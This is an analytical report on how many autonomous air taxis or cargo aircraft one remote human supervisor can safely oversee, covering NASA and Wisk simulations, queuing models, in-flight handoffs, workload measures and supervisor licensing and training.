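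The experts whose discussions Lacher compiled for NASA had more doubts about radio. They asked whether a remote pilot with several aircraft might mix up the aircraft or answer the wrong controller. They also asked whether slow replies would force controllers to leave larger gaps between aircraft, which would reduce the traffic an area can handle. An expert in Uncrewed Systems Technology raises the same concern about speaking to several controllers, and notes that the drones now flying around Dallas avoid the problem because they do not routinely deal with air traffic control.

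The group mainly proposed doing without controllers' separation services where possible. Each aircraft would use sensors and shared flight plans to keep clear of others, much as pilots flying under visual flight rules do by eye. Boeing's plan for 2028 to 2032 keeps the controllers' services but is meant to make their calls rare. This requires less of the regulator at the start, but the 1:3 ratio of supervisors to aircraft then depends on how often controllers call.

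### How often two aircraft need attention at once

The more aircraft a supervisor oversees, the more often several need attention at once. Suppose that each aircraft needs the supervisor's attention a quarter of the time, independently of the others. With three aircraft, the chance that none needs attention at a given moment is 0.75³, or 42 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.25 × 0.75², also 42 percent. Two or more need attention at once the remaining 16 percent of the time. This rises to 37 percent with five aircraft and 76 percent with ten.

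The figure of a quarter is an illustrative assumption. Lovegren would probably call it far too high, since he says supervisors will "not be doing much at all" in normal flight and the aircraft will start an emergency landing without waiting for them. If each aircraft needed attention only 5 percent of the time, a supervisor with three aircraft would have two or more needing attention at once less than 1 percent of the time. With ten aircraft, that would rise to about 9 percent. Wisk's hope of having one supervisor oversee ten aircraft therefore depends on the automation leaving that person very little to do.

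An overlap is also less serious if the waiting task is short. Saephan and Sadler's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* applies queuing theory to radio calls. Calls arrive at an average rate λ, and the supervisor can complete them at a rate μ. The ratio ρ = λ/μ is the utilization, the share of time the supervisor spends on calls. In the paper's model for a single supervisor, known as M/M/1, the average number of calls waiting is ρ²/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the queue grows very quickly.

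To estimate the rates, the researchers timed 1,075 radio exchanges from an earlier NASA simulation of air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco, which averaged about 14 seconds each. They then ran 1,000 half-hour computer simulations for each number of aircraft from four to twelve. As the number of aircraft rose, the wait for a call to be answered grew faster than the share of time the supervisor spent on calls. With four aircraft, the supervisor was on calls 28 percent of the time and a call waited about 6 seconds. With eight, the figures were 55 percent and 17 seconds, and with twelve they were 80 percent and 56 seconds.

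Saephan and Sadler's results lie close to a straight line, so a supervisor overseeing three aircraft, a number they did not model, would be busy a little over 20 percent of the time. They cite earlier research in which people performed worse when they were busy less than 40 percent or more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, six to ten aircraft would give a supervisor a suitable amount of work.

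That conclusion would be risky to apply to a real control centre. The model covers only radio calls and leaves out failures, weather and worried passengers. It also lets the supervisor switch between aircraft instantly, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is unrealistic. But each northbound flight in their scenario needed seven calls, and Boeing intends to need far fewer. If it succeeds, the limit of three aircraft per supervisor will come from rarer events that take up someone's full attention for several minutes, rather than from routine calls.

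### Fixed groups and shared fleets

Three aircraft per supervisor can describe two ways of working. Under a fixed ratio, each supervisor keeps the same three aircraft. In a shared pool, a team oversees the whole fleet, and aircraft move between supervisors as the work changes. Ten supervisors sharing 30 aircraft have the same average load as ten with three each, but they can help one another. NASA calls operations with more aircraft than remote pilots m:N, where m is the number of pilots and N is the number of aircraft.

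Saephan and Sadler suggest modelling a pool of supervisors as a queue with several servers (M/M/c), but they do not calculate the wait. With their figures for eight aircraft per person, the standard formula gives an average wait of about 6 seconds when two supervisors share sixteen aircraft, and 17 seconds when each has a separate group of eight. The pool is faster because neither supervisor sits idle while calls wait for the other. However, the formula assumes that both know all sixteen aircraft equally well. In practice, a supervisor who picks up an unfamiliar aircraft must first find out where it is, what clearance it has and whether anything is wrong with it.

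Boeing's plan lies between these arrangements. Each supervisor has assigned aircraft but can pass them to colleagues in an emergency, which works only if those colleagues can take on more aircraft.

In a second example, a centre has ten supervisors who can each oversee up to three aircraft, for a total of 30. If one aircraft has an emergency that needs a supervisor's full attention, the other nine supervisors can oversee 27, which brings the total to 28. With k such emergencies at once, the total is k + 3(10 − k), or 30 − 2k, so three emergencies would reduce it to 24.

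If all 30 aircraft are already flying when the first emergency happens, the cap leaves two of them without a supervisor, and they cannot wait for the next shift. The centre would have to exceed the cap or have spare staff ready. Eleven supervisors could keep 30 aircraft within the cap through one emergency, and twelve could do so through three. Twelve supervisors for 30 aircraft is a ratio of 1:2.5, so the spare staff reduce the saving that justified the system.

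Boeing expects to have procedures for taking tasks away from a supervisor who is dealing with an emergency, but doesn't say how many spare supervisors there would be. An "average of three" would allow two of the nine remaining supervisors to take a fourth aircraft each, but they would have to do so during an emergency, when the centre is already under strain.

### Handing over an aircraft in flight

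Boeing leaves the details of handoffs to operators and regulators. The fullest discussion is Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*. In May 2022, their NASA project took 13 experts through 25 imagined situations in which one person controlled several aircraft, some of them the size of a Caravan. The experts were three commercial pilots, three pilots of uncrewed aircraft, a dispatcher and six air traffic controllers. Their suggestions are informed opinions that the project did not test.

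The pilots mostly agreed with Boeing about which aircraft to hand over. The supervisor should keep the one in trouble and pass on those flying normally, because a normal flight is quicker to explain. They made an exception for busy airspace. If the aircraft flying normally is on approach to a major airport and the one in trouble is cruising far from traffic, it may be safer to hand over the one in trouble.

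The receiving pilot should have time to spare and already know the area, so the participants wanted pilots who cover the same region to sit together in groups they called "pods". They also suggested software that tracks each pilot's workload and proposes who could take another aircraft. NASA lists a similar tool in slides on supervising several aircraft. The participants thought pilots should be able to set their own workload limits and review a flight before accepting it. This is a sensible protection for the receiving pilot, but the overloaded pilot keeps the aircraft if everyone nearby declines it.

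A planned handoff is easier because the pilots can choose when to do it. The controllers recommended doing it near the edge of a control sector, before the pilot first calls the next controller, since neither controller is likely to need the pilot then. The incoming pilot could watch the outgoing pilot work for a while before taking control. Automation could fill in a checklist with the aircraft's position, speed, clearances, faults and nearby traffic, which the pilots would verify. An emergency may leave no time for most of these steps.

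The group gave little support to keeping dedicated pilots on standby, because that would undercut the purpose of having fewer pilots than aircraft. Some preferred task sharing, in which a colleague temporarily takes over one demanding job and the original pilot keeps the aircraft. This could help when the radio is busy, but it is less useful when the supervisor has to concentrate fully on one aircraft, since someone still has to watch the other two. A company without standby staff needs to give its supervisors fewer aircraft than the cap allows, so it needs just as many people as a company with standby staff and the same number of aircraft.

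The participants could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the other. Boeing's plan also leaves this unclear, because it ties responsibility to accepting the mission intent before departure and dropping the link after the flight. Neither happens when one supervisor transfers an aircraft to another during flight. If a motor failed during the transfer, each supervisor could reasonably believe that the other was in charge.

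Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?* reports that the early work of NASA's working group on these operations included finding the smallest number of people who could safely oversee a fleet. One subgroup is working on best practice for dividing tasks and handing over aircraft, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations*.

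### When one event affects the whole fleet

In both illustrations, trouble with one aircraft is unrelated to trouble with another. That is reasonable for a failed motor or a sick passenger, but wrong for many of the events that would keep a control centre busiest, because they affect many aircraft at once.

Suppose again that each of three aircraft needs attention a quarter of the time. If they need it independently, all three need it at once less than 2 percent of the time. If the same events always affect all three, they need it at once 25 percent of the time. The average workload is the same in both cases, but in the second it arrives all at once. The queueing model also assumes independence, so it probably underestimates waiting times on days when the same events affect several aircraft.

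Weather is the most familiar example of a problem that affects many aircraft at once. A line of storms across a city could force most of the fleet to change route within a few minutes. Zipline's Jon Hanlon told NBAA that its drones handle their own faults, and that the monitoring pilot steps in for things beyond the individual aircraft, such as a change in the weather. If Wisk's automation works as well as the company hopes, its supervisors may also have little to do when one aircraft has a fault, but a lot to do when a problem affects the whole fleet.

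The fleet manager would coordinate the response, but each supervisor could have three new plans to approve while also answering any controllers who call. Supervisors could not count on colleagues to take over an aircraft, because the same storm would be keeping everyone busy. Under the formula 30 − 2k, the number of aircraft the centre can oversee falls by two for each one that needs full attention. With ten such aircraft, every supervisor is occupied and the centre can oversee only those ten. With eleven, there are more aircraft needing full attention than supervisors.

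If a shared communications network fails, several aircraft could lose their links at the same time, and a supervisor overseeing three of them may have to inform three sets of controllers. Handing one aircraft to a colleague on the same network would not help, because the colleague could not command it either.

When a vertiport closes, several electric air taxis may need the same alternative pad, and they have little energy to spare for waiting. Boeing wants vertiport managers to allow for diversions when they schedule landings, which should help with one or two aircraft. The NASA slides list a change at a vertiport, an order for everyone to land, and the loss of a traffic service provider under "fleet-wide plays". A play seems to be a prepared response that can change many flights at once. It would save supervisors a great deal of work, but a mistake in it would also affect many flights.

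### Going back to one pilot per aircraft

The experts in Lacher's paper discussed several options, including changing the ratio of aircraft to pilots during a flight. One remote pilot could oversee several cruising aircraft, and an aircraft could then get a dedicated pilot for complex airspace, such as that around a major airport. That pilot would speak to controllers and follow their instructions as crews do today. Lacher stresses that the paper makes no recommendations and represents neither a consensus of the group nor NASA's official position.

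Assigning a dedicated pilot for part of each flight would be expensive on short flights. If an air taxi spent a third of its flight with a dedicated pilot and the rest in a group of three, the centre would need one supervisor for every 1.8 aircraft in the air. Boeing expects most of its flights to last half an hour or less and to use the busy airspace near large airports, where the NASA group thought a dedicated pilot might be necessary. Boeing argues that fixed routes and agreements with controllers will make this airspace simple enough for 1:3 supervision. Its plans also provide for 1:1, which could be used if these measures fall short, at least in some cities.

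Cargo flights to small airports avoid the busiest controllers but still require some judgment from a pilot. If Craig Milliard had been overseeing three Caravans at three airports like Yolo County, he would have had to follow three separate traffic patterns.

Lacher also describes an arrangement in which each remote pilot covers one air traffic control sector. All of that pilot's aircraft would be on the same frequency with the same controller, so two controllers could not call at once. Boeing mentions this arrangement too. It requires more handoffs, because an aircraft changes pilots each time it enters a new sector. The San Jose to San Francisco route in Saephan and Sadler's study involves four control towers, so with one supervisor for each tower, a short flight would be handed off three times.

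## What simulations have shown about the planned ratios

Boeing's ConOps leaves the choice between one, two and three aircraft per supervisor partly to human factors studies. In July, Wisk (2026) announced the most relevant study, a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor managed three air taxis while talking to air traffic controllers. Wisk says the exercise "substantiates the feasibility" of the 1:3 ratio, but it has released no results that would let others check the claim.

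### Four days of simulated flights

Engineers connected Wisk's Autonomy Lab in Mountain View to Future Flight Central, a nearby NASA facility that simulates a full-scale airport with a 360-degree view. The tests lasted four days, according to Brinkmann, who covered them for the magazine Aerospace America. Wisk supplied the supervisors and NASA the controllers. The simulated aircraft flew on fixed instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, about 65 kilometres apart. On such routes, pilots follow their instruments and a clearance from controllers. Conventional traffic shared the airspace, and the controllers used their existing tools and procedures.

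The test may have been harder than Boeing's planned service because it used existing procedures. Boeing's case for 1:3 relies on new agreements with controllers that would reduce the number of radio calls. If the simulation left those agreements out, the supervisors handled more calls than they would in planned operations, which would make a good result more impressive.

Wisk and NASA wrote the scenarios together and included both routine flights and emergencies. Annie Cheng, who manages Wisk's operations programme, told Brinkmann that in an emergency an aircraft might break off its landing (a missed approach) and land somewhere else. Some scenarios gave one supervisor more than one emergency at a time, which was sensible because simultaneous emergencies are the main risk of giving one person several aircraft. Wisk mentions "worst-case scenarios" but does not say whether they included a storm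 or a network failure that affected all three aircraft.

Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated at a time or per day. Cheng said only that there was "more than one flight in the air at a time", so it is unclear how much of the four days a supervisor spent looking after three aircraft.

### What the measures capture

The researchers recorded two kinds of delay. The first, communication response time, is how long a supervisor takes to answer a controller, so it is directly relevant to the concern about slow replies that Lacher's experts raised. Wisk does not define the second, task latency, but it is presumably the time between a task arising, such as a new route to approve, and the supervisor dealing with it.

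They also measured situation awareness, which means knowing what each aircraft is doing, what that implies and what will probably happen next. A common method is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions such as which aircraft has the least battery charge. Another is to ask participants to rate their own awareness. Self-ratings are weaker evidence, because people usually don't know what they have missed. Wisk does not say which method it used.

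For workload, the researchers used two questionnaires. NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, asks participants to rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, with a high number for poor performance. In the full version, participants also compare the six scales in 15 pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight *w*, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings *r*:

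TLX = Σ(*w* × *r*) / 15

Suppose a supervisor gives these answers after a session with two emergencies:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 |

The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, which here would be 47.5, so a TLX score means little unless the researchers say how they calculated it. Researchers also have no generally accepted score above which a task becomes unsafe, so the index is better for comparing two arrangements than for approving one.

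The Bedford Workload Scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, comes closer to offering a pass mark. People using it judge whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction, which leads them to a rating from 1 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the workload was satisfactory, 4 to 6 that it was tolerable, and 7 to 9 that it was intolerable but the person still finished the task. A 10 means the person gave up. The scale is based on spare capacity, the attention left over for anything else, which a supervisor needs when a second aircraft gets into trouble. A company could, for example, decide in advance that no supervisor should give a rating above 6.

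On each questionnaire, supervisors usually give one judgement of the whole session. A supervisor who was overwhelmed for 40 seconds in an otherwise quiet half hour might still report a moderate workload, even if an aircraft was lost during those 40 seconds.

Low workload does not prove good supervision either. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a study by Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her team with Wing, a drone delivery company. Pilots oversaw drones flying from 10 to 24 bases, called "nests", and had to keep them clear of other aircraft. Workload and situation awareness hardly changed with the number of nests. When pilots handled two traffic conflicts at once, their overall workload was the lowest in the study, but their situation awareness fell. This may be because they concentrated on the traffic display and did less with everything else. Their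 performance did not suffer, according to the summary, but a test that measured only workload would have missed the drop in awareness.

Adams also concluded that the need to communicate affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did. This supports Boeing's emphasis on reducing radio calls and is a reason not to treat Wing's high numbers as evidence for air taxis, whose supervisors have to talk to controllers.

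### What the word "safely" rests on

Wisk concludes in its announcement that autonomous flight with human oversight "can safely handle complex air traffic coordination scenarios". The announcement includes no response times, workload scores, error counts or number of supervisors. No NASA paper containing these figures has been found, so outsiders cannot yet check the company's safety claim.

NASA's involvement gives the test some weight. The agency helped write the scenarios, and Brinkmann reports, citing Wisk, that both partners evaluated the findings. But Wisk made the announcement, and NASA's own words are more cautious. In an overview of its research on autonomous aircraft, quoted by Ryan, NASA says that one pilot "could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely" in the future. NASA was describing the aim of a research programme, not assessing Wisk's simulation.

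Press reports differed in how firmly they stated the result. Aerospace Testing International wrote of a simulation "showing that" one supervisor can manage three aircraft, while Ryan wrote that it "evaluated whether" one could. Wisk's release supports either reading, since its text uses the cautious wording and its subtitle makes the stronger claim. A quotation from Wisk's Erick Corona also varies between sources. In Flying Magazine's *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (2026), he says the company has "successfully tested" the ratio with NASA for the first time, but in the release on Wisk's website, he says only "tested".

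Cheng told Brinkmann that the exercise was meant to show how the number of flights could grow. It was also meant to persuade people inside and outside the industry that controllers could handle such flights "without major changes" to the way they work. Those are reasonable aims for a demonstration, but to find the safe limit, researchers would add aircraft or emergencies until supervisors began to make serious mistakes, and then set the ratio well below that point. None of the published accounts mentions a run with four or five aircraft. So even if every scenario went well, the public does not know how much spare capacity the supervisors had with three.

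### Where the figure of four aircraft comes from

Brinkmann's article on the Wisk simulation also refers to NASA findings from January 2026 that monitoring more than four aircraft at a time could overwhelm one person. This would favor Wisk, whose ratio stays just below that limit. The study behind the findings, by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology, is less definite than the article.

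Their paper appears to be *User-centered Design of Unmanned Aerial System Ground Control Station Interface for Multi-Vehicle Operations*, by Sun, Carmody and colleagues. *Human-Machine Teaming* (2026), a volume of papers from the January conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), lists Michael Politowicz and Eric Chancey of NASA Langley among the paper's authors. As the title indicates, the paper is mainly about the design of the supervisor's screen.

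Aerospace America describes three kinds of work in the study, which are easy to run together:

- Real flights. Five drones flew at the same time at Langley's test range, on simple departures, loops and arrivals at a simulated vertiport. Each supervisor watched only one drone, so this was not a test of one person with five aircraft.
- Simulations. Supervisors monitored several aircraft at once and gave feedback as they went along, including on how the screens should present information.
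- Static mock-ups. Operators looked at still versions of a display with ten vehicles. They worried about the amount of information and said that monitoring ten would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station.

From this work, the researchers concluded that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. They did not write that four is safe or that five is too many. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation, was summarising what she had heard when she said that "more than four aircraft would be problematic". The speakers may have put it more strongly in the presentation than in the paper, but the passages that Aerospace America quotes leave the numbers between four and ten open, and the evidence about ten consists of opinions about still pictures. Six months later, Brinkmann, who wrote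 both articles, presented Stouffer's reading as a NASA finding.

More important for Wisk, the paper also reports "consistent feedback that operators would not be able to monitor multiple vehicles at once". The operators said they would need automation to handle the routine parts of a flight so that they could deal with emergencies. Taken literally, the feedback counts against having one supervisor watch even two aircraft. It fits fairly well with Boeing's plan to leave the monitoring to software, but under that plan the supervisor depends on the software to notice every problem that matters.

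Politowicz told Aerospace America that the safe number was "a much harder question to answer than we realized". He thinks it depends on what the operator has to do, and that the answer for a small drone may not hold for an air taxi.

*MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, an earlier Langley paper by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes the software on which NASA bases this research. In 2021 and 2022, six operators each supervised 17 simulated flights, and seven operators took part in tests with real drones. Each operator had only one aircraft at a time. The operators generally liked the software but found its error messages unclear, and one did not notice a lost link until after the flight.

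In 2022 the team also tried two aircraft at once, one real and one simulated, with researchers rather than study participants as the operator and crew. The trial exposed the risk of sending a command to the wrong aircraft. The team recommended that the software make the operator confirm which aircraft is selected before each command, but warned that this safeguard may weaken with use because people can start confirming out of habit, without reading what they are confirming. Pop-up alerts got in the way of switching between aircraft, and the operator needed more information about the aircraft that was not selected.

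### Wisk's earlier tests

Before the NASA simulation, Wisk had tested its supervisor's interface with both pilots and non-pilots. In one round, a supervisor overseeing several aircraft had to respond to several instructions from controllers to leave the planned route. After each round, Wisk changed the interface or the procedures. Wisk said that some of the approaches it tried improved performance significantly and others only moderately, but that it could not share specific findings. How pilots and non-pilots compared is therefore not known.

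Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) describes a broader programme. The company's human factors team first uses software to model the order of a supervisor's tasks and predict when they will pile up. People then manage several virtual aircraft in a simulator, in normal flight and when things go wrong. The team counts the tasks they complete and the errors they make, measures their reaction times, and gives them the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

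The team also tracks participants' eye movements and the variation in time between their heartbeats, which tends to shrink under mental strain. Eye tracking seems particularly useful because it could show that a supervisor busy with one aircraft did not look at the other two for three minutes, which the supervisor might not remember afterwards.

These methods are good, and the error counts are more informative than anything in the July announcement. Wisk says it turns the results into design requirements, such as which alerts should come first. It doesn't publish the results or say how many errors would make it lower the ratio.

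### What would establish a safe ratio

No agreed test exists for a supervision ratio. In July 2025, one part of NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations was finishing a paper on evaluation methods, and the group was setting up another team on validation and verification. But any convincing test would need enough suitable participants, enough hours, realistic event rates, a comparison with piloted flight, and a definition of failure set beforehand.

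Participants in simulations should resemble the people who will do the job. Wisk's supervisors may know the system far better than a new recruit would. A ratio that suits the average supervisor may also be too high for the least able person who passes the training. Simulations should include full shifts, since a supervisor may handle an emergency well after 30 minutes but badly after seven hours.

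The number of emergencies in a test limits what a perfect record can show. Suppose Wisk's supervisors dealt with 80 emergencies in the four days and never failed. If the true chance of failure in each emergency is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. This is still 5 percent when *p* is 0.037, so a perfect record would be compatible with failure in almost one emergency in 27. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. The calculation also treats the emergencies as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence if a few people repeat similar scenarios.

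Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often emergencies occur. If one flight in 10,000 has an emergency that needs the supervisor, a failure rate of 3.7 percent means about four failures per million flights. If one flight in 100 does, it means 370. Researchers can pack many emergencies into a day of simulation to collect data quickly, but they then need real event rates to interpret the result. Frequent emergencies also keep people alert, so a short test is a poor measure of complacency.

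Boeing has promised that supervising several aircraft will be at least as safe as today's flights, so testing that promise requires a comparison with piloted flights. Researchers could run the same scenarios with a pilot in a simulated cockpit, with one supervisor per aircraft, and with one supervisor for three aircraft. The one-to-one runs would let them separate the effect of moving the person to the ground from the effect of adding aircraft.

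Such comparisons need a lot of data if they rely on rare failures. Researchers would need about 1,140 emergencies in each arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent. Comparing response times would require far fewer emergencies, since each one gives a measurement, and Wisk and NASA already record response times.

The definition of failure might include two aircraft coming too close, a command sent to the wrong aircraft, or a controller's call that goes unanswered for 30 seconds. Researchers who define failure after seeing the results can too easily decide that a bad moment did not count. Wisk says its July simulation was "establishing key benchmarks", which suggests that some benchmarks did not exist before the test.

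The table lists what the published accounts report for each test.

| Test | Participants | Duration | Events | Piloted baseline | Failure criterion set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk and NASA, 2026 | Wisk supervisors; number not given | Four days; hours not given | Emergencies, sometimes more than one at once; rate not given | None reported | None reported |
| Langley and Florida Tech, 2026 | Operators; number not given by Aerospace America | Not given | Not given | None reported | None reported |
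| Langley usability tests, 2021–2022 | Six in simulation, seven with real drones | 17 flights each in simulation | Planned reroutes and emergency landings | None reported | None reported |
| Langley two-aircraft trial, 2022 | None; researchers operated the aircraft | Several weeks | Not given | None reported | None reported |
| Wisk interface tests | Pilots and non-pilots; numbers not given | Several months; hours not given | Several instructions from controllers | None reported | None reported |
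| Wisk workload programme, 2025 | Number not given | Not given | Normal and off-nominal scenarios | None reported | None reported |
| Oregon State and Wing | Drone pilots; number not given by Aptima | Several trials | One or two traffic conflicts; bad weather | None reported | None reported |

The Langley tests before 2026 were about usability, so they did not need a pass mark. Wisk, however, uses its July simulation to support a ratio for carrying passengers. The simulation would be much stronger evidence if Wisk and NASA published the delays and errors they recorded and repeated the scenarios with one aircraft per supervisor.

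Wisk did not fly its Gen 6 prototypes in the July exercise, according to Flying Magazine, which expects the partners eventually to combine real flights with simulated traffic. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* reports that the company has not said when the work might move out of the simulator.

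## Who may become a supervisor and how they are to be trained

The number of aircraft one person can safely oversee depends partly on who that person is. Airlines usually select applicants who seem suited to the job and have the qualifications the regulator requires, such as a licence, a number of flying hours or a medical certificate. They then give initial training on their own aircraft and procedures, and check that trainees can do the work before letting them do it alone. Wisk and Reliable Robotics have described whom they want as supervisors and, in general terms, how they would train them. No standard that a supervisor would have to meet at the final check has been found.

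### What US rules require today

The FAA licenses pilots under Part 61 of its regulations. To command a cargo Caravan in cloud for a Part 135 carrier, a pilot generally needs a commercial licence, an instrument rating, a medical certificate and 1,200 hours of flying.

Air taxis that take off vertically and cruise on a wing belong to a separate category, powered lift. Under the temporary rules explained in the FAA's *Pilot Training and Certification for Powered-Lift Operations* (2024), pilots add a powered-lift rating to the certificate they already hold, plus a type rating for the particular model. Aviation Week's *How Pilot Training Is Developing* reports that trainees need 50 hours of flight time in the category, some of which a simulator can replace. This training suits companies whose aircraft have a cockpit, but Wisk's Gen 6 has none, so nobody can log time at its controls.

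There is no specific licence for remote pilots of large civil aircraft. Martos and Duerksen (2026) point out in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* that the FAA's only training and licensing rules for remote pilots are in Part 107. Those rules cover drones under 55 pounds that stay within the pilot's sight and generally below 400 feet. The FAA sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy.

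The FAA is also preparing Part 108, a rule for drones flown beyond the operator's sight. It has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which has been under government review since July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule is unlikely to cover the aircraft in these plans. The committee that first recommended it proposed limits of 1,320 pounds and 400 feet, and AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* describes a framework for low-altitude drones. A Caravan's cargo alone can weigh more than twice the proposed weight limit, and Wisk (2023) told a community group at Los Angeles airport that Gen 6 would fly at 2,500 to 4,000 feet.

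For now, therefore, developers of larger aircraft depend on individual permission. The FAA has mostly given this through exemptions, which also let it gather data before it writes permanent rules. A 2024 law also lets the agency waive any of its regulations for certain uncrewed operations. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority*, applicants for such a waiver don't have to show a public benefit, but they must meet the same safety standard as for an exemption. A company could presumably request a waiver from parts of Part 61. That might allow its first supervisors to start work, but it would not establish whom other companies may hire.

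### Wisk's unsettled job description

Gary Gysin, then Wisk's chief executive, called the supervisor's role "more akin to ATC [air traffic control] than a traditional pilot" in Roland Berger's *Urban Air Mobility* (2021). In its later article on the new role, Wisk left open whether supervisors should be commercial pilots, air traffic controllers or both. The company said it was testing with the FAA and NASA to find out what the requirements should be, and that it would suggest requirements to the FAA, which would make the final decision.

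Wisk's 2023 slides for Los Angeles list "new pilot supervisor approvals" and an "alternative path to Part 61". The second phrase could mean a licence outside Part 61 or a different way of getting one under it. In the same slides, Wisk also promises crew qualification requirements "for Part 61", which favours the second meaning. The company does not seem to have got much further since. Aviation Week, drawing on a 2025 industry conference, reported that Wisk was still working on crew qualifications for Part 61. No proposed licence, minimum experience or syllabus from Wisk has come to light since.

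The ConOps sets no training or certification requirements in its sections on the supervisor's role, although the supervisor takes legal responsibility for the flight. For other jobs, Boeing wants ground crew to be "trained and certified" to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly, expects controllers to learn how air taxis perform, and leaves the licensing of passenger hospitality staff to regulators. A short section on the workforce calls for public and private investment in training, "traditional aviation skills", and knowledge of highly automated electric aircraft, but it covers the whole workforce and does not specify which of those skills a supervisor needs.

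Wisk is more definite about opening the job to people whom pilots' medical rules exclude. It gives the example of a wheelchair user, who it says could not qualify to fly a commercial airliner. The FAA can make an exception for someone with a stable disability who shows that they can fly safely. But Wisk has a good point, because a supervisor does not have to push rudder pedals or help passengers out of a cabin.

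Other medical standards are harder to dismiss, because a supervisor has to read a screen, hear controllers and stay conscious. One who collapses leaves up to three aircraft unattended until a colleague notices. Air traffic controllers, whom Gysin thought the closer comparison, also have to pass medical examinations. Wisk says not just anyone could do the job but doesn't say which of the pilots' medical standards it would keep.

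Aviation Week reports that Wisk will use scenario-based teaching and simulator exercises to test how supervisors make decisions in real time. It says this matters because the remote pilot "must intervene and take control of the aircraft in emergencies". Wisk says its supervisors cannot take direct control, so the journalist may have meant only that they can send commands. In that case, supervisors would need practice in choosing well from a list of commands, rather than the many hours of practice needed to fly the aircraft by hand.

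In 2024 or earlier, Wisk advertised for a manager to develop the training curriculum for its operators, crew members and ground staff (*Airline Operations Training Manager*). Applicants needed seven years' experience of training under Part 135 and a certificate as either a flight instructor or an airline transport pilot, the highest grade of pilot licence. The person who designs the supervisors' training will therefore probably be a pilot, even if the supervisors don't have to be.

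### Licensed pilots at Reliable, and less certainty at Joby

Reliable Robotics has been clearer about whom it wants. In 2021 it described a control centre staffed with "professional pilots", according to Airframer's *Private control centre flies Caravan over populated region* (2021). Pilots would bring their existing credentials and skills to remote work and move into it through existing training programmes. The people known to have worked at its control stations fit this description, including its chief pilot, Elissa Zavora, and Danah Tommalieh, the commercial pilot who commanded the 2023 flight with nobody aboard.

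The announcement did not specify which licence or how many hours a remote pilot would need. Reliable said that remote pilots would no longer be limited to specific aircraft types or the same routes. A pilot who flies one Caravan route every day gets to know its hills, weather and radio frequencies, but a remote pilot who covers many routes and several types has more to learn, a training problem Reliable did not discuss. The company hopes to certify its system for any aircraft, which could make different types feel alike from the desk, though they would still differ in range, speed and what happens when an engine stops.

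Casey Klebba, Reliable's director of remote piloting, said at the time that flight tests were helping the company develop "human factors guidelines for commercial remote piloting". He did not say whether these would cover training and hours on duty or only the layout of screens and controls.

Much less is known about the supervisors of the former Xwing system. Craig Milliard monitored the 2022 demonstration flight as ground controller, and a pilot on the ground was in charge when Joby flew the same system across the United States. It is unclear how either company selected and trained these people.

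Joby runs a flight academy in Watsonville, California, but it prepares people to fly the company's piloted air taxi. Students can start with no experience, earn a commercial licence and an instrument rating, and then take Joby's own course on city flying. If Joby decides that its ground supervisors should be licensed pilots, the academy could supply candidates, though they would still need a course on working from the ground.

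The table sets out what each company has made known.

| Company | Selection | Qualification | Initial training | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisk | A wider pool than for pilots, including some people barred by medical rules | Undecided; Wisk will suggest requirements to the FAA | Scenario-based teaching and simulators; no syllabus known | No standard known |
| Reliable Robotics | "Professional pilots" | Existing credentials; exact licences not specified in 2021 | Existing programmes, then a move to remote work | No standard known |
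| Joby, formerly Xwing | Unclear for ground supervisors | Unclear for ground supervisors | An academy for onboard pilots; unclear for ground supervisors | Unclear |

### What a supervisor would have to learn

The companies have not published a syllabus, but Boeing describes the supervisor's duties in enough detail to derive much of one. For comparison, Martos and Duerksen list the skills that a remote pilot would need beyond those taught in an ordinary pilot's course. They were considering an aircraft about the size of the Caravan, with one pilot for each aircraft.

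| Skill | What the trainee must learn to do | In Martos and Duerksen's list of extra skills? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the mission intent | Judge the route, weather, battery reserve and landing sites, and reject a poor plan | Only in part, under changes in the weather |
| Radio work for several aircraft | Answer the right controller for the right aircraft | For one aircraft only |
| Diversion | Choose another destination or an emergency landing place, and get there with the energy left | Yes |
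| Lost link | Predict what the aircraft will do, try backup links and notify controllers by other means | Yes |
| Handoff | Pass on or take over an aircraft without losing track of its state or of who is responsible | Only at an airport, for take-off or landing |
| Two events at once | Decide which aircraft comes first and what can wait | Not for two aircraft |
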